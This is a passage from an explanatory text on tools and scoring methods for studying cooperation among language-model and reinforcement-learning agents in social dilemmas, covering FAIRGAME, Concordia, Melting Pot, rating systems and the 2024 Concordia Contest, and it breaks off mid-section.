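FAIRGAME is for games with a payoff table and a short list of named actions. The researcher writes a configuration file with the settings and a prompt template with the wording. The code fills placeholders in the template with the payoffs, the round number, the history and other details, so the researcher can change the payoffs and the story in the prompt independently.

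The main settings, with their values in the first study of the prisoner's dilemma, were:

| Setting | Values in the first study |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Three versions |
| Maximum number of rounds | 10 |
| Whether players know that number | Yes or no |
| Language model | Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Language of the prompt | English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese |
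| Personality of each player | "Cooperative" or "selfish" |
| Stated probability that the opponent has a given personality | 0, which leaves it out of the prompt |
| Outcomes that end the game early | None |
| Messages before each move | Off |

The code first checks that the two files are compatible. If the researcher asks for all permutations, it then creates a game for every combination of player characteristics. Personalities can be paired in three ways: both cooperative, both selfish, or one of each. With three payoff versions and two conditions for whether players know the final round, this makes 18 games. Buscemi and colleagues ran each one 10 times with each of four models in each of five languages, for a total of 3,600 games. Each game had 10 rounds and two players, so the models made 72,000 decisions.

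Enumerating the conditions makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one, but each new setting multiplies the number of games. For example, a sixth language would add 720 games. The first study had only two players per game, although a later extension allows three.

Payoffs in the study were penalties, so lower numbers are better:

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Lowest δ that supports cooperation |
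|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the lowest chance δ of another round at which cooperation can be an equilibrium for players who cooperate until the other defects. As calculated earlier, this is (T − R)/(T − P). The study's games stopped after 10 rounds, so these values only indicate how hard it is to sustain cooperation in each version. It is hardest in the harsh version and easiest in the mild one.

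The harsh version also fails the usual condition that 2R > T + S. If two players take turns exploiting each other, each alternates between losing 0 and losing 10. Their average loss is 5, the same as if they had always cooperated, but their cooperation rate is only 50%.

### What the first FAIRGAME study found

Buscemi and colleagues ran the experiments from 10 to 15 February 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all four. Their table of models lists GPT-4, but the results refer to GPT-4o. Players defected in most cases. All four models defected more in the harsh version and cooperated more in the mild one, as expected from the thresholds above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 became more cooperative over the 10 rounds. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh version and less cooperative in the other two, which is hard to explain by the payoffs.

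Personality had a large effect: pairs of selfish players mostly defected, and selfish players exploited cooperative partners. Since the prompt almost told the players what to do, this is mainly evidence that the models followed instructions. Language also had an effect, although the payoffs were the same. Penalties were generally lower in English and stayed high in Mandarin Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large. Crude translation errors are a less likely cause because native speakers had corrected the machine translations, but a word for "selfish" can still be harsher in one language than in another.

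The effect of knowing the number of rounds is unclear because two passages in the paper conflict. One reports that penalties in English were lower for GPT-4o and Claude when the number was unknown, while the other reports that penalties were higher in every setting when the number was unknown.

The study also included the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they match, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. By the last round, pairs of Claude players matched almost every time, while pairs of Llama players still mostly failed to match.

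Buscemi and colleagues then scored each model on how much its results varied between repeated runs, between languages, between the harsh and mild payoffs, and from round to round. They divided each measure by its maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, and treated higher scores as worse. Penalizing variation makes sense for languages but not for payoffs, since a good player should respond to incentives. An agent that ignored the payoffs would get the best score on that measure. Llama scored as the most stable model in the prisoner's dilemma, which does not mean that it played best.

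The models may also have been remembering the game rather than reasoning about it. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), who introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, argue that simply asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma is not a valid experiment, because the model has trained on many papers about it. A common remedy is to keep the incentives and change the story. Buscemi and colleagues tried this with plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. The models still cooperated at a high rate and, when asked, identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. The new story evidently did not hide the game well, although recognising a game when asked does not show that the models relied on that knowledge during play.

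### Alympics and InterLab

Mao and colleagues also found that language models recognised the prisoner's dilemma and repeated textbook conclusions about it. They built their demonstration around a less familiar game, the water auction, which combines several standard games. Players try to survive for 20 days. Each day they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidders get water until too little remains to meet anyone's need. Players who go without water lose health, and the daily loss grows the longer they go without.

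Code holds the auction rules and keeps the record. The prompts contain the rules, the player's earlier replies and the results of past auctions. This design allows richer games than a payoff table does, but the researcher has to program each one. The published base classes store settings, players and records, and leave the rules of each game to the user. People can also play in place of agents.

In the demonstration, a 2023 version of GPT-4 played 10 games in each of six settings. Without invented biographies, 36% of players survived when water was scarcest, 76% at the middle level and 98% when it was most plentiful. Adding a biography, such as a brilliant but awkward mathematician or a charismatic marketing executive, made no statistically significant difference at any of the three levels, but ten games are too few to detect a small effect. The wording may also explain the contrast with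 FAIRGAME, since "selfish" points directly to a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, while a career in marketing gives little indication of how much to bid for water.

InterLab, a Python toolkit from the ACS research group, mainly provides components for building experiments rather than ready-made games. It has interchangeable actors, environments and memory systems, and a web interface through which a person can play. A researcher can ask for replies in a fixed data format, such as one field for the move and another for the reason. This makes parsing more reliable, though the move may still be illegal or unwise. InterLab also logs each model call within a hierarchy of steps, so a researcher can trace a strange result back to a particular prompt.

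InterLab can also copy the state of an environment. A researcher could stop a game after round 5, make one player defect in one copy and cooperate in another, and compare what follows. This isolates the effect of a single move more directly than separate runs or averages over many games. However, the developers listed game-theoretic scenarios among their future plans, so a user who wants a standard dilemma has more to build than in FAIRGAME.

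### Concordia's game master

Concordia borrows its design from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what they want their characters to do and a game master describes what happens. In Concordia, an agent can attempt anything it can put into words. Suppose several villagers share a forest, and one agent's action is "Alice cuts down two extra trees after dark." In the original 2023 design, the game master works through four questions:

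1. What is the state of the world? (Eight trees are left, and Bob is asleep nearby.)
2. What happens as a result of the action? (Alice fells one tree before the noise wakes Bob.)
3. What do the players observe? (Bob sees Alice with an axe.)
4. How do the grounded variables change? (The forest falls from eight trees to seven, and Alice gains one.)

Grounded variables are quantities that the simulation tracks explicitly, like money, votes or trees. They let the game master reject impossible actions, such as spending more money than an agent has.

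With a payoff table, the same actions always give the same payoffs. In Concordia, the game master instead draws an event from a probability distribution:

event ~ p( · | state of the world, attempted action)

Alice might therefore cut down both trees in one run and neither in the next. Nobody has written down the probabilities, which come from the language model and the prompt.

#### Entities, components and engines

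Version 2.0 of Concordia, released in July 2025, reorganised the library using a structure taken from video-game software. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure, in which everything that acts is an entity with little more than a name and a set of components. Each component is a reusable piece that handles one aspect of the entity, such as memory or planning, and can combine Python code with language-model calls.

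An entity responds to two commands. On "observe", its components process new information. On "act", each context component supplies text, such as a relevant memory, the current plan or an answer to "What kind of person am I?" A single acting component combines these texts and returns one action. The context components can then update themselves based on that action. A researcher can test whether planning makes agents more cooperative by adding or removing the planning component and leaving the others unchanged.

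An entity can also stand for a company, a government agency or a court, with components that determine how the group reaches its decisions.

Concordia's game master is an entity, like the agents, so researchers can configure it the same way. One component could look up payoffs in a table while another narrates the result. This allows anything from strict coded rules to free invention by the model.

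In Concordia, a separate piece of code called the engine controls when entities act. With the simultaneous engine, all entities act in the same step, which suits the prisoner's dilemma or a market where traders submit orders together. With the sequential engine, entities take turns in an order that is fixed or chosen by the game master, which suits conversation. Concordia also supports asynchronous play, in which entities act at any time, as people do on social media.

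Concordia's flexibility takes a lot of code. According to United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), standard examples with two to four agents take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and those with custom game masters and payoff rules take up to 1,600. The university's web application lets people build Concordia simulations by filling in forms. It includes 38 templates, some for game theory, and can resume a failed run from a saved point. The application uses Concordia 2.4.0 with two small changes to the game master, so its results may not match those from the unmodified library.

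### Three purposes for a simulation

Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt a classification of role-playing games to distinguish three reasons for building such a simulation. An evaluationist wants to find out which agents perform better, which requires standard scenarios, clear measures of success, and tests with different partners. Variation in results should come from the agents or from planned changes to the scenario, so an inconsistent game master is a serious problem.

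A dramatist wants a good story, so the game master may give the villain information that the hero lacks, or bend the rules to make a scene more exciting. A simulationist wants to model how people or institutions behave, so causes and effects in the simulation need to resemble real ones. Because these aims conflict, Vezhnevets and colleagues advise choosing one main purpose for each scenario. For example, a game master that rescues losing players to create suspense would ruin a comparison of strategies.

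The simulationist use is probably the hardest to get right, as Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) show in detail in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. They used Concordia and the language model Gemma 2 to recreate classic psychology experiments. In a 1959 experiment, people performed a dull task and then told someone else that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that a small payment does not justify the lie, so people change their opinion of the task instead.

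At first the simulated participants did not get bored. Some treated turning pegs on a board as meditation or a test of concentration. Others were happy to help the stressed experimenter whatever the payment. The team rewrote the instructions and gave the agents memories that the task was tedious and that $5, the modern equivalent of the small payment, was very little money. Agents built on the theory of cognitive dissonance then gave the task an average rating of 0.92 after receiving $5 and 0.09 after receiving $200, on a scale from −5 to 5. Agents without a built-in theory gave average ratings of 1.15 and 1.33, respectively.

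The comparison with the simpler agents suggests that the scenes alone did not produce the effect. But the team adjusted the simulation knowing the classic result, so reproducing that result is weak evidence that the simulation would predict a new one. The original Concordia paper recommends making as few specific modelling choices as possible and testing predictions on new data. Matyas and colleagues argue that the adjustments are informative because they reveal assumptions that the original theories left unstated. This defence is reasonable if researchers report the adjustments as fully as this team did.

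### Should code or a language model apply the rules?

Coded rules give exact payoffs, and a researcher can check before the experiment that the game is a dilemma. They also make the referee repeatable, but not the whole run, because language-model players may still answer the same prompt differently. However, players can do only what the programmer anticipated. In a coded version of the shared forest, Alice can take one share or two, but she cannot offer to guard the forest at night, bribe Bob or propose a new rule. Some research questions are mainly about actions like these.

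A language-model referee allows all of them, but its judgements affect the results. If Alice's bribe works, the reason may be that Bob's agent accepted it or that the referee rated a successful bribe as more plausible. If the referee misjudges 2% of actions, a game with four players and 20 rounds, or 80 actions, has a 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ chance of at least one mistake, which is about 80%. In a game with a shrinking resource, one early mistake affects every later round.

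Concordia's release notes record failures in both language-model and programmed referees. In September 2024, the developers changed the game master's prompt to reduce how often it equivocated. That October, they fixed a payoff component that crashed if a player's action contained a colon followed by a space, and in November they fixed a bug that kept some players from seeing outcomes. The last two were ordinary programming errors, which are easier to deal with because a programmer can reproduce them, fix them and write tests for them. In August 2025, the developers substituted simple text editing for some language-model calls in the components that tell players what has happened.

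Researchers have found several compromises:

| Approach | What it protects against | What remains open to error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | Replies that the referee cannot interpret | The consequences of each action |
| Code calculates money, votes or points | Wrong totals and impossible transfers | How the referee translates free text into quantities |
| The game master only reacts to players | Events that push players towards a result | Its judgement of what their actions achieve |
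| A separate model scores the outcome | Agents grading themselves | The scoring model's own biases |

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) takes the first approach in Concordia by having agents answer multiple-choice questions, while the game master still generates the effects. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments, uses the last two. Its game master steps in only to stop one agent from forcing another to act. It does not introduce corruption or change decisions, and its prompt does not include a preferred outcome. A separate language model looks for misconduct in the transcripts. The Concordia Contest also divided the work. A game master resolved actions, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a reward model that scored the outcomes.

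A language-model referee probably adds little to a standard social dilemma, since the payoffs are already known. It is more useful when researchers want to learn which actions agents will think of. Even then, code can handle every quantity that affects the score. Researchers can measure the referee's reliability by saving a set of situations and actions, submitting each to the referee many times, and counting how often the outcomes agree. If Alice's bribe succeeds half the time, a difference in outcome between two agents that each tried it once is very weak evidence that the agents differ.

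## How are agents scored when results depend on the other players?

Even if the referee makes no mistakes, an agent's points are hard to interpret in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so perfect play guarantees a certain result against any opponent, and a researcher can ask how far an agent falls short of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects is guaranteed at least 1 point a round, but can earn more only if the other player cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers can measure an agent in mixed-motive games only relative to a population of other agents.

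### The winner depends on the population

Suppose tit-for-tat and a program that always defects play in matches of ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. Against the program that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 points, with 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Its opponent earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

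| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-defect earns** | 14 | 10 |

Researchers get a table like this from cross-play, which means testing agents in every combination and not only with copies of themselves. To turn it into a ranking, they also have to decide how often each opponent turns up. If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat and players meet at random, the average scores are

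tit-for-tat: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p

always-defect: 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

Tit-for-tat does better only if 17p > 1, so it must make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Longer matches lower this threshold, because the loss in the first round matters less. With n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), or 1/397 for the 200 rounds of Axelrod's first tournament.

Adding a third strategy can change the order of the first two. With equal numbers of tit-for-tat and always-defect players, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 points and always-defect averages 12. If an equal number of always-cooperate players join, always-defect scores 50 points against each of them, while tit-for-tat scores only 30. Always-defect then leads with an average of 24.7, ahead of tit-for-tat at 23 and always-cooperate at 20, because it can exploit the new players.

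Replicator dynamics, the model in which successful strategies spread, offers a way to discount victories of this kind. In the version that proceeds in steps, the update is

new share = old share × (the strategy's average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

If tit-for-tat and always-defect start with equal shares, the population averages 15.75 points. Tit-for-tat's share becomes 0.5 × 19.5/15.75, or about 62%. It rises to about 74% in the next step, and always-defect eventually dies out. If tit-for-tat starts at 5%, below the threshold, it dies out. If all three strategies start with equal shares, always-defect grows at first, but the players it exploits become rarer. After two steps tit-for-tat earns slightly more than always-defect, and it stays ahead.

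Tewolde and colleagues reported payoffs before and after 1,000 such steps and found a similar reversal among language models. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best to second-worst as the population changed.

The final population still depends on the starting shares, and the speed of change depends on the payoff scale. Adding 100 points to every score in the table would leave the threshold at 1/17, but the first step from equal shares would raise tit-for-tat only to 52%. The speed can affect the result if a researcher stops after a fixed number of steps. The formula also fails if payoffs are negative, so a game scored in penalties needs rescaling first.

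### Why rating systems disagree

Researchers often want a single ranking without choosing a population by hand. Common methods disagree even about tit-for-tat and always-defect:

| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, equal shares | Points earned | Tit-for-tat leads, 19.5 to 12 |
| Elo, from match results | Who outscored whom | Always-defect leads |
| Voting, one vote per opponent | Who did better against each opponent | A tie, 1 to 1 |
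| Deviation ratings | The cost of switching to each strategy | A tie, at −0.94 each |

Elo, originally a rating system for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

In the Elo system, a rating lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. Elo requires a winner, so in a mixed-motive game someone has to define one. If the winner is the player with the higher game score, always-defect beats tit-for-tat 14 to 9 in every match and gets the higher rating, even in a population where it scores less overall.

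Even with a sensible definition of winning, Elo has two well-known problems, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. First, it cannot represent cycles. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for matches whose results are certain. Second, it is sensitive to clones, which are copies or near-copies of an agent. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If there are ten copies of B, most of the evidence about A and C comes from close matches against B, and Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

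#### Treating tests as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each test as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Suppose agents A, B and C are ranked on five tests. C ranks above each rival on three tests, and A ranks above B on four. A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so Elo rates them equally. Many voting rules would choose C because it beats each rival on most tests.

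Three of these rules help explain the contest results below. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for each rival it beats in a majority of tests, and half a point for a tie. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. Maximal lotteries treats the vote margins as payoffs in a new game and gives each agent its probability in that game's equilibrium. An agent that beats every rival gets a probability of 1, while agents in a cycle split the probability. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries resist clones, but Copeland's method does not. OpenSpiel includes code for all three.

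Voting uses only the order of scores within each test, so it also works when scores from different tests are not comparable, but it ignores how large each difference is. In the tit-for-tat example, always-defect gets one vote for earning 10 points instead of 9 against a defector, and tit-for-tat also gets only one vote for earning 30 instead of 14 against a cooperator.

Whether voting predicts results better than Elo depends on the voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven people negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They repeatedly ranked the players using most of the games, then used the ranking to predict the order of finish in the rest. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. The Borda count, another common voting rule, did significantly worse than Elo.

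#### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, offer a method that resists clones, keeps the size of payoffs and works for any number of players. It treats the choice of which agent to enter as a game, with the cross-play scores as payoffs. Imagine a referee who draws an agent for each player according to a plan that everyone knows. Before the draw, any player may commit to one particular agent instead. If nobody can gain on average by committing, the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser relative of the Nash equilibrium that allows players' choices to be coordinated. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who commits to it:

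rating = average of (payoff with this agent − payoff with the agent drawn)

Ratings are never above zero because no player gains by leaving the plan. Many plans may meet this condition, so the algorithm looks for the one that players would lose most by leaving. It makes the highest rating as low as possible, holds constant the ratings of the agents at that value, and repeats the process for the others.

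For tit-for-tat and always-defect, the plan gives both players tit-for-tat with probability 1/17 and both always-defect with probability 16/17. A player who commits to tit-for-tat loses nothing in the first case and 1 point in the second, for an average loss of 16/17. A player who commits to always-defect loses 16 points in the first case and nothing in the second, for the same average loss. Both strategies are therefore rated about −0.94.

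The tie makes sense because each strategy is the best reply to itself, so neither player would want to switch alone. But a population of tit-for-tat players earns three times as much as a population of defectors, and the ratings do not reflect this. Marris and colleagues expect their method to favour strategies that can earn high payoffs, since equilibria that players lose a lot by leaving tend to have higher payoffs. This example suggests the tendency is not reliable in social dilemmas.

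The method's main advantage is its resistance to clones. If someone enters 17 copies of always-defect and one of tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat ranks last by average payoff, with 10.17 points to always-defect's 10.22, but the deviation ratings stay the same. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the copies are there. If they are an accident of who entered, they should not affect the ranking. But if 17 of every 18 opponents in real use would defect, a user needs the ranking to reflect that. Lanctot and colleagues object similarly to methods that ignore duplicate tests, because an evaluator may want to give some tests more weight.

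Deviation ratings also produce many ties. Marris and colleagues applied them to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. GPT-4o tied for first place with Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on different tasks, so the tie is informative, but it does not help someone who has to pick one model. The method also needs a payoff for every combination of agents, which for the seven-player Diplomacy data would require a table with more than 10³² entries. Until recently, the method was also hard to try. Tewolde and colleagues believe that theirs is the first public code for it.

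### Melting Pot: testing agents with strangers

All of these methods start from a fixed list of agents. If agents learned by playing with one another, a good score may show only that they are used to each other's habits. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, measures how well they do with strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, reduce the design to a formula:

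substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the map, objects and rules of the world, without any agents. The focal agents are the ones being tested, and the background population is the other agents they meet. Researchers may train the focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

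There are three ways to mix the two groups. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same focal agent. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to making self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be rare on the road or outnumber all others.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, scores can depend heavily on the mode. Suppose each of eight players plays one match against every other player. Seven tit-for-tat residents with one defecting stranger average 27 points a match, while a single tit-for-tat visitor among seven defectors averages 9. An agent that always defects would average 10 in both cases, so it does far worse than tit-for-tat as a resident and slightly better as a visitor.

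Many scenarios test whether an agent can adapt to local customs. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries in three colours, and berries ripen faster the more there are of the same colour. Players get 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four focal agents who prefer red join twelve players who plant green. The four are too few to make red the main colour, so they do best by accepting green berries. Agents that have learned only to plant red will slow the harvest for everyone, including themselves.

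New scenarios are fairly easy to make because a new background population changes the problem without a new world. Designers train background players with special rewards and can link the learned behaviours with a short script. One such player in Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of the polluted-river game, cleans only if others are cleaning. The first release had more than 80 scenarios in 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 substrates and let players have different roles with different abilities.

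#### What training scores hid

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms and with a "prosocial" version of each, in which all players shared their rewards. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the ordinary versions during training. When they played with strangers, their scores fell much closer to those of an agent that moves at random. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to deal with defectors. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

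In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same agent. One algorithm did badly in this mode in a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, although it did well in training and in the other test scenarios. Its agents had specialised, and each relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

*marl-jax* (2023), which introduces a library for training such agents, reports an especially large gap between training and test scores in Daycare, a substrate with parent and child roles. Two algorithms scored about 66 and 68 in training. Both scored below 1 in two test scenarios, but they scored 109 and 126 in a third. A raw score therefore also depends on the partner's helpfulness and the agent's role, so a score near zero does not by itself prove that the agent failed to adapt.

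#### The choice of zero and one

To compare scenarios, Melting Pot rescales scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. Agapiou and colleagues report that in about a dozen scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which can make other agents' rescaled scores look too high. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

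Rescaled scores are most misleading in Coins, a two-player social dilemma, where the random agent's score is so negative that every other agent looks good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate, though a researcher who saw only the rescaled scores could have concluded that they had.

The algorithms' rankings were not stable either. In 2021 the order was V-MPO, OPRE and A3C. In 2022 a modified A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they gave ACB a component for handling rewards of very different sizes, which only V-MPO had used before. If so, the first ranking mostly measured the benefit of that component rather than the algorithms' merits.

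The focal agents' score also leaves out how they affect the other players. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured the background players' rewards and how equally those rewards were shared. Prosocial agents did worse on average by the main score, but background players usually earned more when they met them. In Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, background players earned far more, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

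#### A winner that may not have learned to cooperate

In 2023, 23 teams submitted agents to a public contest that used this method, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later estimated each entry's cooperative abilities. It used labels for the abilities each scenario required, such as following conventions, and a statistical model in which success becomes more likely the more an agent's ability exceeds the demand. Top entries were more likely to score well when a scenario required no cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries seemed to cooperate better.

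The contest's organisers say the winning team had written fixed rules for particular substrates. Hiding the background population does not prevent this, because teams can still study the substrate. Tešić and colleagues' estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which they say need to be less sparse and overlap less. But the estimates are consistent with the organisers' own analysis. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of focal and background agents, and cites the differences as a reason to look beyond the focal agents' average.

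### The 2024 Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest applied the same approach to language models in late 2024, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reported the results in 2025. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All of the agents ran on one small model, Gemma 2 9B, with a limit on the number of calls per step, so no team could gain an advantage by using a stronger model. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, such as memory, calculations and the questions the model should consider before acting. The contest therefore compared ways of using one 2024 model, and its results give little evidence about what later models can do.

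The scenarios came from five substrates:

| Substrate | What the players do | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Each can break a promise to cooperate |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends | Friends prefer different pubs, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices | Both gain from a deal, but each wants a better price |
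| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike or work | A strike helps everyone, but those who work keep their wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate a defensive alliance between two villages | Each village has to contribute and satisfy its own people |

The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could score well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. They could then use an agent's own points as a measure of cooperation. Resident scenarios tested whether copies of an agent kept cooperating with one another when a few unfamiliar agents joined them. Visitor scenarios tested whether an agent could recognise that others were cooperating and join in. Some scenarios included uncooperative partners, to check that agents did not cooperate blindly.

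The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Scenario averages varied widely, and one came close to 0.9. A stubborn partner may make the theoretical maximum impossible for any agent to reach, so the overall average does not mean that agents took 43% of their chances to cooperate.

A comparison with another agent in the same scenarios is easier to interpret. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Most of the rest did about as well, and some did significantly worse.

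The organisers had also labelled the skills that each scenario required before the contest began. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers take this as evidence that the contest measured the intended skills, but the small number of substrates weakens this evidence. Persuasion is on the published list of skills for every substrate except Haggling, so its apparent effect is hard to separate from anything else that makes Haggling easier.

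Overfitting may also have lowered the scores. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on the public development scenarios. Several participants reported that their agents did much better on those than on the 14 unseen scenarios in the final evaluation. The organisers acknowledge that the results may reflect agents tailored to particular scenarios rather than a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate. They also note that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which lowers a score for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

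#### The leader that finished last

The contest ended with a cross-play round between five leading entries and the baseline. An agent called in2ai_megamind entered it with the highest Elo rating and finished last, below the baseline. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had been fourth by Elo in the first phase. Other ways of combining the same first-phase results had put it anywhere from second to thirteenth:

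| Ranking method | in2ai_megamind, first phase | taehun_cgcal, first phase | in2ai_megamind, final six | taehun_cgcal, final six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1st | 4th | 6th | 1st |
| Maximal lotteries, repeated | 1st | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Copeland | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Ranked pairs | Tied 1st | 8th | 4th | 1st |
| Maximal lotteries, each run counted separately | 2nd | 13th | Not reported | Not reported |

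The organisers write that the same three agents ranked highest under every method. This is true of the final six, but in the first phase the top three varied by method.

Part of the reversal may be chance, because the first-phase leader was only 24 Elo points ahead of the eventual winner, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. The change of opponents may also have mattered. In2ai_megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and a counter that works against the organisers' background players may fail against other strong entries. The winning agent looked for common ground between the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

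The former leader's place in the final also depends on the scoring method. It came fourth by Copeland score because it beat the baseline and one other finalist in a majority of comparisons. Elo also takes into account how often an agent wins and loses, so heavy losses to the top three could explain why the same agent came last by Elo.

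## How can group structure be varied?

The contests just described tested each agent against opponents that the organisers had chosen. Researchers can also vary who meets whom, and this can determine whether cooperation pays. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let a be the share of a cooperator's partners who cooperate, and let b be the same share for a defector's partners. Their average points per round are

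cooperator: 3a

defector: 5b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 4b

If players in a large population meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors always earn more. If cooperators meet only one another, they earn 3 points and defectors earn 1. Networks and teams can affect cooperation by making one type more likely than the other to meet cooperators.

### Four structures in code

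For random matching, the code shuffles the list of players each round and splits it into pairs or larger groups. A fixed network is a list of links between players, who meet only their neighbours. Teams need a membership list, a rule for who meets whom, and a rule for whether points go to the player or the team. In linked groups, a player's payoff also depends on what people in another group do, so the payoff function needs both groups' actions as input.

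| Structure | Available without new code | What the researcher still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | EGTtools and OpenSpiel's replicator dynamics, which assume it | Elsewhere, a few lines that shuffle and pair the players |
| Fixed network | Axelrod-Python, from a list of permitted pairs; NetLogo and Mesa, from links between agents | In NetLogo and Mesa, the game itself |
| Teams | Axelrod-Python, for the pairings only | Team scores, and strategies that treat teammates differently |
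| Linked groups | Gambit, if there are few enough players for a payoff table | For larger groups, a payoff function in an environment such as PettingZoo's |

A list of permitted pairs can represent several group structures. For example, six players in two teams of three form 9 pairs of rivals and 6 pairs of teammates. Giving Axelrod-Python only the 9 rival pairs produces a tournament in which teammates never play each other. The list can also reduce the number of matches in a large experiment, because 50 agents form 1,225 pairs, but only 100 if each agent plays just four neighbours.

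### A tournament between teams

Super-additive cooperation is a hypothesis about why people cooperate even with partners they will never meet again. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulated the evolution of strategies in groups whose members could transfer resources to one another. Neither repeated play within groups nor competition between groups reliably sustained cooperation on its own, but the two together did. With repetition alone, cooperation broke down once strategies could evolve that gave more to stingy partners and less to generous ones. Competition between groups limited these strategies.

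*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests the idea with a tournament in which six agents, all running on the same language model, play matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players can leave a match early, and each has too few rounds in total to play every match to the end. Every five rounds, the model drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it. The prompts call the two moves "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid hinting at cooperation.

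Tonini and Galke ran three conditions five times with each of three small open models, for 45 tournaments in total. The table gives the cooperation rate over all rounds, then the rate in the first round of each match.

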